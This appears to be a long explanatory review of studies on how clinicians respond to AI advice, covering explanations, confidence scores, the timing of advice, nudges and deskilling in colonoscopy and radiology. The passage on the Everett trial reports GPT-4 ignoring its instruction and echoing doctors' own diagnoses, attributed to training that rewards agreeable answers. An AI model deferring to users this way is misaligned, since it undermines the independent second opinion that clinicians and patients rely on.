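Testing how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice could be cheaper in VR than in a physical ward. In *Using virtual reality to investigate bias and discrimination in clinical decision making*, 35 practitioners from 14 NHS trusts completed a simulation of clinical decisions. The simulation did not include AI, but researchers could add AI advice to a similar scenario and give every participant the same patient.

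### Whether immersion itself raises trust or reliance

Two studies have used VR to measure patients' trust in medical robots. Patients' trust differs from clinicians' because a patient usually cannot check the diagnosis.

*The AI of the Beholder* (2025) reports one study in which 87 people watched healthcare robots of varying appearance, and another in which 177 people experienced a consultation with a robot in VR. The robot's appearance had no detectable effect on trust. Trust depended instead on how serious the diagnosis and treatment were, how competent the robot seemed, and the participant's personality and attitudes. The second study added both VR and the medical situation, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of immersion.

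*Enhancing Patient Acceptance of Robotic Ultrasound through Conversational Virtual Agent* (Song, Pabst and colleagues, 2025) compared three headset views with a standard robotic ultrasound scan. Through the headset, participants saw the real room, a mixture of real and virtual images, or a fully virtual scene. The last two views hid the robot. Trust, comfort and acceptance were higher with the headset views than in the standard scan. But every headset view also included a talking virtual assistant that appeared to hold the probe, so the assistant may have produced the improvement. Hiding the robot may make the scan less frightening, but it does not make the robot more reliable, so trust gained that way is not better calibrated.

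None of these experiments shows that immersion by itself raises trust or reliance. The coffee-machine study gives some support to the idea that people judge AI advice less well when the display makes the advice hard to check. A monitor could cause the same problem, and a headset that made checking easier might help people judge the advice better.

A direct test would give clinicians the same right and wrong advice in a headset and on a monitor, and count how often they followed it. Suppose doctors accept 17% of unsafe advice on a monitor, the rate at Imperial when requests for help are excluded, and 27% in a headset. Researchers would need about 270 trials of unsafe advice with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If each doctor used one display and received two unsafe recommendations, the study would need about 270 doctors, seven times as many as took part at Imperial.

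## Explanations, confidence scores and the timing of advice

Clinicians can judge AI advice only if they have some way to check it. Designers have tried explaining the AI's answer, showing a confidence score, changing when the answer appears, and flagging doubtful cases. Each of these should lead clinicians to accept more correct advice and less incorrect advice. A design that leads them to accept more of both makes the AI more persuasive but does not calibrate their trust.

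### Explanations for doctors and for the public

An explanation should help if it exposes a flaw the clinician can recognise. Suppose software classifies a mole as cancerous, and a heat map shows that it relied on a ruler lying beside the mole. A dermatologist then has a good reason to ignore the result.

In an early large test of this idea, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases with AI predictions. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when an ordinary AI came with explanations drawn on the image, but fell sharply when the researchers used a deliberately biased AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations did not keep clinicians from being misled, even though they plainly highlighted irrelevant details such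 as low bone density.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis. Participants saw photographs of skin on an ordinary screen. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The language model received the prediction from a separate image classifier and supplied reasons for it.

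In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 lesions was a melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without the AI. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. The table shows how much each format changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Format | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
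| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. They still gave the best overall result, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. On these figures, if all errors count equally, a written explanation works better than a prediction alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

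The participants were also poor judges of the text. When the AI was right, written explanations had the clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images where dermatologists had rated the explanations as low in quality. In one case where the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the written explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, so this would sound convincing to someone who did not know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

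The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The AI was correct in about 79% of cases. Working alone, the doctors put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. That figure rose by 25.8 percentage points with the bare prediction and by 17.7 with the written explanation, but the difference between the two formats could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed with any format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted its errors.

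The data don't fully support that conclusion. Doctors who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. A doctor who swaps their own wrong answer for the AI's wrong answer has followed bad advice, but their score stays the same. The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more, which gives some support to the idea that experience protects. However, the researchers classed people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, and this also describes someone who doesn't know the harder diseases.

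One clear benefit of written explanations was that the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that Xu attributes the difference between clinicians and lay people to how they use the AI: clinicians check it against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

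### When more explanation went with lower accuracy

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) comes closer to testing an overlay, because two of its formats marked the suspected tumour on the image. Seventeen radiologists, five oncologists and six other clinicians involved in breast cancer care classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They began without AI and then used four versions of the software, with ten images for each:

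- a diagnosis with no explanation
- the same, with a probability for each possible diagnosis
- the same, with the tumour's estimated location marked
- the same, with separate areas of high and low confidence marked

Clinicians' accuracy was about 74% when the software gave only a diagnosis, and no different when it added probabilities. Accuracy was about 7 points lower with each version that marked a location. The most detailed version also took longer to use, and clinicians found it harder to understand. Self-reported trust did not differ clearly between versions. Clinicians did better with every version than they did alone.

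Everyone used the versions in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images towards the end could explain part of the fall in accuracy. The experiment also can't show whether the marks drew attention to the wrong tissue or gave people too much to interpret. The software was right about 81% of the time, so clinicians may have lost some accuracy by rejecting correct advice.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

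*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, which found a benefit from longer explanations. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw advice from GPT-4 in a different form: a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. Each group had 23 to 30 radiologists.

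Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher than with the brief answer and 9.7 points higher than with the list. Neither the brief answer nor the list was clearly better than no AI.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that seeing the AI's reasoning helped radiologists spot its mistakes. Their counts support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with a list of five diagnoses, but not when it is compared with a brief answer. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 25% to 31% with the brief answer, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. With the list, they followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. The list can look complete, which may discourage radiologists from considering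 other diagnoses.

A simpler reason for the advantage over the brief answer is that the AI gave better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 for the brief answer and 13 for the first diagnosis on the list. In cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the brief answer. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in these cases.

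The researchers reply that this comparison removes the cases where AI support mattered most. A separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The format may therefore help radiologists somewhat, but the 12.2 points combine the effects of the explanation and of a more accurate AI.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. Jabbour's team tested whether explanations could undo the harm from a biased AI. Spitzer's team changed both the AI's answers and their format, while Xu's team kept the same kind of prediction and varied how it was explained. Participants' knowledge also matters. A radiologist can check a chain of reasoning against the scan and notice a step that doesn't fit, but a member of the public looking at a mole has little to check the reasoning against.

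The explanation also has to contain something the user can check. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the AI's prediction, but not what the AI detected there. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when a heat map was added, so most of the gain came from the predictions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested explanations modelled on dermatologists' own reasoning. The average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% when the explanations were added, although 20 of them did worse.

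Clinicians also have to use the explanation. In the simulated intensive-care unit at Imperial, there was no clear evidence that doctors looked at explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is much quicker to read than an explanation. It is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the results with a score of 90% are right. Suppose software produces 1,000 findings, scoring 800 of them at 95% and 200 at 60%. If the scores are calibrated, 40 of the first group and 80 of the second are wrong. A clinician who carefully checks only the 200 lower-scoring findings could catch two-thirds of the errors with a fifth of the work, but would miss the 40 errors with high scores.

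In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) looked for this pattern in an experiment with 28 clinicians and the same four versions of the breast ultrasound software. When the score was below 90%, clinicians trusted the advice slightly less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than with no score. A confidence score should have this effect, but the AI probably gave low scores to harder images, which would have slowed clinicians down anyway.

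The results for high confidence scores are less convincing. Rezaeian and colleagues report that high scores increased trust and led to over-reliance, but the increase in trust could be due to chance. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower with high scores and 8.7 points lower with low scores, yet they report the smaller difference as a real effect and the larger one as chance. These results are hard to reconcile, so the experiment is weak evidence that high scores make clinicians careless.

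Outside diagnosis, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer questions about planning meals for diabetes. Showing the AI's confidence improved their accuracy, but questions from the AI meant to make them think harder did not. Each format had only 18 participants, but the result suggests that extra mental effort does not always lead to better decisions.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

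People often stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Asking doctors to decide before they see the AI's diagnosis should protect their independent judgement, although they may then stick with their first answer even if it is wrong.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared two timings for AI advice with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's opinion first. The other 43 answered using conventional resources such as medical websites, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

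Doctors scored 85% when the AI's advice came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% when they used conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI's advice came first (95% confidence interval 1 to 16).

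The 75% figure comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's opinion, because the trial had no separate group without AI. Some of their improvement to 82% may therefore come from a second look at the case. After the doctors saw the AI's opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12.

The trial also found signs of anchoring in the AI. In the second-opinion group, doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to ignore those answers when making its own assessment, but in a sample of 29 cases its output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Language models tend to agree with their users, partly because training rewards answers that people like.

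A second opinion is valuable because it is independent, so the case for using AI as one is weaker if the doctor's answer influences it. Suppose a doctor gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, and an AI working alone would get 15 of those 20 right. If seeing the doctor's answer leads the AI to repeat the mistake in five of the 15, it can correct only ten. The simplest solution is to run the AI before it receives the doctor's answer and hide the result until the doctor has decided.

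Xu and colleagues also randomised whether the AI's advice came before or after participants' own judgement, and found no difference in final accuracy among either doctors or the public. But more people were deferential when the advice came first. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among doctors who saw written explanations. Experience, which seemed to protect doctors, may therefore protect them less when they have not yet formed an opinion.

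The two studies are consistent if anchoring on the AI helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong. The AI in Everett's trial scored close to 90% on its own, better than the doctors, so staying close to its answer would usually have helped. The trial did not include deliberate errors, so it provides little evidence about what happens when such a system fails. Consulting the AI first may give better average results, while having the doctor assess the case first offers more protection against the AI's mistakes. Hospitals that require an independent first reading are choosing the doctor-first approach.

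### Nudges against automation bias

A nudge is a small change to how a choice is presented that leaves people free to decide. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a randomised trial of 72 doctors. All were registered in Pakistan and had at least ten hours of training in using language models. Each doctor evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

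The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. For each case, they then saw an accuracy rating, shown as a number and a traffic light. This was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. It was meant to direct the doctors' attention to the cases that needed it, since nobody can examine every recommendation equally closely.

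Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or close to zero. The doctors saw both parts of the nudge together, so the trial can't show whether the traffic light would work without the reminder about accuracy.

The benefit could also be smaller in practice. Half the cases contained an error, so the warning light had far more errors to flag than it would in routine use. Planted errors may be easier for other language models to detect than natural ones. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, in which case the light would reassure the doctor about wrong advice.

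### What could work during a live procedure

None of these experiments involved a live procedure, so any conclusions about colonoscopy or surgery are inferences. Some of the designs would take too long to use during a procedure. The step-by-step explanations in Spitzer's experiment averaged 189 words, which would take about 47 seconds to read at four words per second. In the colonoscopy recordings that Troya and colleagues used, people responded to a polyp in about three seconds. A surgeon could read a long explanation while planning an operation, but not safely while moving an instrument.

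An overlay has room for a colour, an outline or a short number, and any of these could show a confidence score. For example, a solid outline could mark a confident finding and a dashed one a doubtful finding. Adding much more would be risky, since the most detailed marks in the breast ultrasound study slowed clinicians down and confused them even on still images. A traffic light would be quick to read, but it would need a second AI to check the first in a fraction of a second. A busy clinician may also take green to mean that no check is necessary.

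Instead of putting the reminder about accuracy in the overlay, a team could discuss the software's error rate and typical failures before the procedure, when there is time for questions. It is unknown whether the doctors would still remember the warning an hour later.

Asking the doctor to decide first is difficult when software is searching for lesions, because a polyp may leave the picture before a delayed box appears to mark it. It is easier when the software classifies something the doctor has already found. An endoscopist could hold a polyp in view and record whether it looks precancerous before seeing the AI's label. Image classifiers would also avoid the anchoring that Everett's team found in GPT-4, if they receive only the video and not the doctor's opinion.

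A more serious problem is that explanations, scores and colours usually appear only when the AI has found something. If it misses a polyp, the doctor sees no box or score. To warn doctors about missed lesions, the software would have to give information about the search itself, for example by showing that part of the bowel wall is out of view or that the picture is too blurred to analyse. The gaze-guided tones in the Japanese colonoscopy trial worked this way. They prompted doctors to look at the edges of the screen whether or not a computer had found anything there.

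## Whether clinicians lose skill when they work with AI

Explanations, confidence scores and second opinions protect patients only if the clinician can judge the case without the AI. Daily work with AI might weaken that ability. The little evidence available comes mostly from colonoscopy, because endoscopy units already record how often doctors find polyps and can turn the software off for a day to see how doctors perform without it. The October 2026 review by Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, from Poland.

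### How AI could weaken unaided work

"Deskilling" covers several processes, which differ in how long the loss should last once the AI is gone. The most familiar is lack of practice, in which people slowly get worse at a task they have stopped doing and improve again only by doing it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Polyp detection is a less obvious candidate for this kind of loss, because the doctor still steers the instrument and watches the whole video when the AI's boxes are on the screen.

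Doctors may also become less vigilant because they see the software as a safety net. This should do the most harm while the AI is running. It would affect unaided procedures only if the doctor stayed lax out of habit, and that habit should fade fairly soon after the AI is permanently removed.

One specific way clinicians could lose skill is by narrowing their visual search. Troya and colleagues found that doctors searched more narrowly when the AI's detection boxes were on. A doctor who carried that habit into an unaided procedure would miss polyps near the edge of the picture, including some they would recognise if they looked there. An eye tracker could detect the narrower search, and the habit should fade as the doctor gets used to searching alone again.

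Lower motivation depends on the AI still being in use elsewhere. A doctor who has the software on Monday but not on Tuesday may see Tuesday's procedures as second best and put less effort into them. Removing the AI altogether should end the drop in effort almost immediately.

AI could also improve clinicians' skills. Each time the software draws a box around a polyp the doctor had overlooked, the doctor can learn a little from it, and should retain anything learned this way when working without the software.

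### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an Olympus polyp detector at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the detector arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The researchers excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the detector arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

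| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Adenoma detection rate (ADR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With a drop of that size, doctors would find an adenoma in 60 fewer patients out of every 1,000.

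The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is a comparison between two periods, and patients were not randomly assigned to them, so this was not a randomised trial, although people often describe it as one. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial called ACCEPT, in which the software was on or off depending on the date of the procedure. Dates therefore separated the 22.4% group from the 25.3% group, although Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the paper does not make clear whether every unaided patient in the later period was part of the randomisation. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that colonoscopies were "randomly done either with or without AI assistance" after the AI arrived, which is a fair description of the later period, but readers could easily take it to cover the main result.

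### What else changed in the Polish centres

In a before-and-after comparison, any other change can look like an effect of the AI. A large change came in the middle of this study, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopy, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

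The doctors might have hurried because they were busier, but their total workload may have risen much less than these figures suggest, since the study counted only diagnostic procedures and the centres had stopped doing screening ones. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out, so nobody can check whether inspections got shorter.

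The patients may also have differed. Those in the later unaided group were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the researchers did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in 35% of the earlier cases and 40% of the later ones. If patients from the waiting list had milder symptoms and fewer adenomas, adjusting for age and sex would not have corrected for that.

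The procedures done with AI offer a rough test of whether the doctors lost skill. If they had, and the patients had stayed the same, AI should have made up for some or all of the loss, since it raises the ADR by about 8 points in trials. In Poland, the ADR with AI was 25.3%, still below the unaided rate of 28.4% before AI was introduced. It was 2.9 points higher than the rate for unaided procedures in the same months, but that difference could be due to chance. The ADR for the two later groups combined was 24.0%. A general fall like this would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas. It would also fit a loss of skill that affected the doctors even when they used AI, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

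The fall also varied widely between centres. The ADR dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest initial rate, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the centre with the lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. That would explain why the rate fell furthest at the centre where it started highest, but it would explain the overall fall only if the four centres together had an unusually high rate that autumn. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. Since both groups ended at the same rate, the women's high initial rate may be what needs explaining.

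Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. Across the 1,382 later procedures, each doctor averaged 39 with AI and 34 without it. Even allowing for the procedures the researchers left out, it is hard to believe that people with decades of experience forgot how to recognise a polyp in that time, while still working unaided on many days. If the effect is real, it probably reflects vigilance, visual search or motivation. Budzyń and colleagues also favour such an explanation, suggesting that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

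The paper is a good reason to look for deskilling elsewhere but only weak evidence that deskilling caused the fall. The researchers take a similar view in their reply to published letters, where they describe the study as a way of generating hypotheses.

### The Norwegian study, with the AI taken away

The doctors in the Polish study worked with AI on some days and without it on others, and it was never withdrawn. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) instead followed 13 Norwegian doctors before AI was introduced, while they used GI Genius, and after it was removed. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies at three outpatient clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Seven were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 previous colonoscopies,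 and six were experienced, with more than 1,000.

The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than the ADR. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory result.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

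The AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate at the start, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they saw no deskilling and no lasting improvement.

However, the lack of a significant change does not show that the rate stayed the same. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Given a first-phase rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a last-phase rate between about 23% and 31%. The data are therefore compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland, and with a small improvement.

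The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The unadjusted odds ratio in the Polish study was 0.70, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.90, which overlaps with the interval in the Norwegian study. An odds ratio of 0.8, or a fall of about 4 percentage points, would fit both.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit the explanations based on motivation and visual search. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough for its removal to affect them much. Some participants disliked the sound it made, and the researchers say experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use it effectively.

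The difference in outcome measures also matters. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, was almost identical before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), so the doctors may have been missing small growths. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm and could therefore miss this kind of loss. It also depends on doctors estimating size by eye.

The results for the inexperienced doctors are also hard to interpret because the last phase came, on average, well over a year after the first. Doctors at that stage normally improve with experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill from using the AI. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and their patients were older than in the first, which by itself raises the number of polyps.

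### Three years of data from Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so the doctors worked both with and without it throughout. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI. The researchers had matched the patients to make the two groups similar. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

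The researchers tracked performance by keeping a running total of how far results departed from a target. In procedures without AI, doctors who started with an ADR of 25% or more kept improving, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), overstates the findings when it calls them the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot rule out that AI slowed the doctors' improvement, even though their results kept rising. The editorial notes that the research team included developers of the software. It also wrongly says that performance in the Polish study fell after AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced doctors. All 19 Polish doctors were experienced, and they were still using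 AI on other days.

The Japanese study and the one it contrasts with both measured unaided work by doctors who were also using AI. So doctors regaining their skill once AI is removed cannot explain why only one study found a decline. The length of the studies might explain it, because a dip in the first few months could be hard to see in a three-year trend.

In a critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) focus on a different part of the data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI and 16 in those examined with it. They also found 79 high-grade adenomas, the kind closest to becoming cancer, without AI and 72 with it. Henry and East propose that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

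In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, large enough for a doctor to see without AI. The team thinks the two groups of patients more likely differed in some way the matching did not capture. This is persuasive, because small boxes would have to distract a doctor enough to miss a 2 cm tumour.

The percentages in the exchange also exaggerate the difference. The reply gives high-grade adenomas as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the 79 cases without AI are 4.6% of about 1,700, and each group had 2,356 patients. As shares of patients, the figures are 3.4% and 3.1%, which are practically the same. The gap for cancers is larger, at 1.3% without AI and 0.7% with it, but it is based on 47 cases.

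The letter concerns what doctors found with the AI on, so it does not show that they lost skill. Its more lasting point is that the ADR may become a weaker measure of how well patients are protected from cancer if software raises it by pointing out tiny growths. A high ADR has been a good sign because it showed that the doctor had inspected the bowel thoroughly. The same caution applies to a fall in the rate when the software is off.

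### Radiologists who stopped using AI

A study of chest CT scans gives the clearest picture of clinicians losing skill and then recovering it, although its design leaves a lot of room for doubt. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used 980 scans that three senior radiologists had reported before they had any AI. After about 26 months of using AI to find lung nodules, the radiologists stopped and reread their own old scans without it. They reread them again after three months without AI.

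They had originally reported at least one nodule in 37.8% of the scans. The share fell to 26.5% just after they stopped using AI and rose to 43.2% three months later. Most of the change was in nodules of 5 mm or less.

The original reports came from ordinary clinical work, whereas the later readings were part of a study and used only the images, which could explain some of the initial fall. The rise from 26.5% to 43.2% is a fairer comparison because the conditions were the same both times, but the radiologists were reading scans they had seen a few months earlier. Nobody independently checked which nodules were real, either. If the radiologists had only recovered their old skill, the rate should have returned to about 38%. It went higher, so they may have become more willing to report doubtful spots, some of which could have been false alarms.

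Still, a large change that reverses within three months looks like a change in attention, search or willingness to report, because radiologists who had forgotten what a nodule looks like would probably not recover so quickly. If so, the risk would be greatest in the first days after a system fails, when the hospital has had the least time to adjust.

### What patients gain while the AI is on

Any loss of unaided skill has to be weighed against the benefits of AI. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Doctors using AI also found advanced growths in slightly more patients (12.7% compared with 11.5%). The benefit seems to extend to beginners. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and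 colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from randomised trials in that group.

Results from routine practice have been less impressive. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports an ADR of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without across 17,604 procedures, with no gain in advanced adenomas. Heise online's *Colonoscopy study* describes a German randomised trial in private practices, with 914 patients and ten doctors who had each performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies. Their ADR was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

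Budzyń and colleagues suggest a troubling explanation for the better results in trials. If doctors use AI for half their patients and become worse at examining the other half without it, the AI will appear to help even if it only makes up for harm it has caused. Their own figures could be read this way, since the detection rate with AI (25.3%) was higher than the rate without it (22.4%) but lower than the rate before AI was introduced (28.4%).

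*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) largely avoids this problem. It compared 42 randomly selected US Veterans Health Administration facilities that received GI Genius with 97 that had to wait for it, across more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of 4.9 percentage points between the two changes. Because the control facilities had not received the devices, deskilling among their doctors cannot explain the gain.

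GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that doctors' detection rates improved by similar amounts whether they started low or high. But after adjustment, the doctors did not find more cancers or sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that can also become cancerous. The researchers could not tell which individual procedures had used the AI, so the study does not measure the doctors' unaided skill. Dominitz and colleagues say the effects on deskilling and cancer are undetermined.

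*AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) reports an encouraging early result from an analysis of US health records. The rate of interval cancer, which is cancer that appears between colonoscopies, was nearly half the rate under earlier practice. But the analysis compared two periods, as the Polish study did, so other changes in care could have contributed.

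### Whether lost skill matters if the AI is always there

Suppose AI raises the ADR by g points when it is on, and a loss of skill lowers it by l points when it is off. If the AI is on in a share s of procedures, patients as a group benefit when

s × g > (1 − s) × l, or s > l / (g + l)

If AI raises adenoma detection by 4.9 points when it is on, as in the veterans' study, and unaided detection falls by 6 points, as in Poland, AI has to be on in more than 55% of procedures for the gain to outweigh the loss. At 99%, the average gain is about 4.8 points. On this simple measure, a hospital that always uses AI could accept a serious loss of unaided skill. This calculation assumes that both figures are true effects of AI, that they would apply to the same doctors, and that every adenoma is equally important.

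Some doctors see nothing wrong with such a trade. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish paper. They argue that a doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They compare this to how people adapted to calculators and autopilot. In their view, it becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. Dominitz, speaking to GI & Hepatology News, made a similar comparison with blind-spot indicators in cars. Drivers may come to depend on them and have more accidents without them, but the indicators may also prevent accidents.

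The calculator is a poor comparison for current polyp detectors because it is so rarely wrong that its user can safely forget long division. Detectors miss some polyps, and doctors then need the skill that the software was supposed to replace. The help can also be uneven. In the veterans' study, AI did not increase detection of sessile serrated lesions, so a doctor who had stopped searching carefully would find fewer of them even with the AI working.

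In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov add that current systems do not warn the doctor about a poorly exposed bowel wall or a hurried examination. Researchers could measure whether the doctor's attention moves to these tasks, as the idea of reallocation requires. The narrower search that Troya and colleagues measured is not encouraging, although their participants were only watching recordings.

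Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many lesions the software misses. If a future detector found practically every lesion an expert could find, a doctor's ability to search unaided would matter only when the detector broke down, and a backup device might protect patients better than regular practice. As long as detectors miss lesions, doctors still have to search in every examination. Skill in judging marked lesions would matter in either case, because somebody has to decide whether to remove them.

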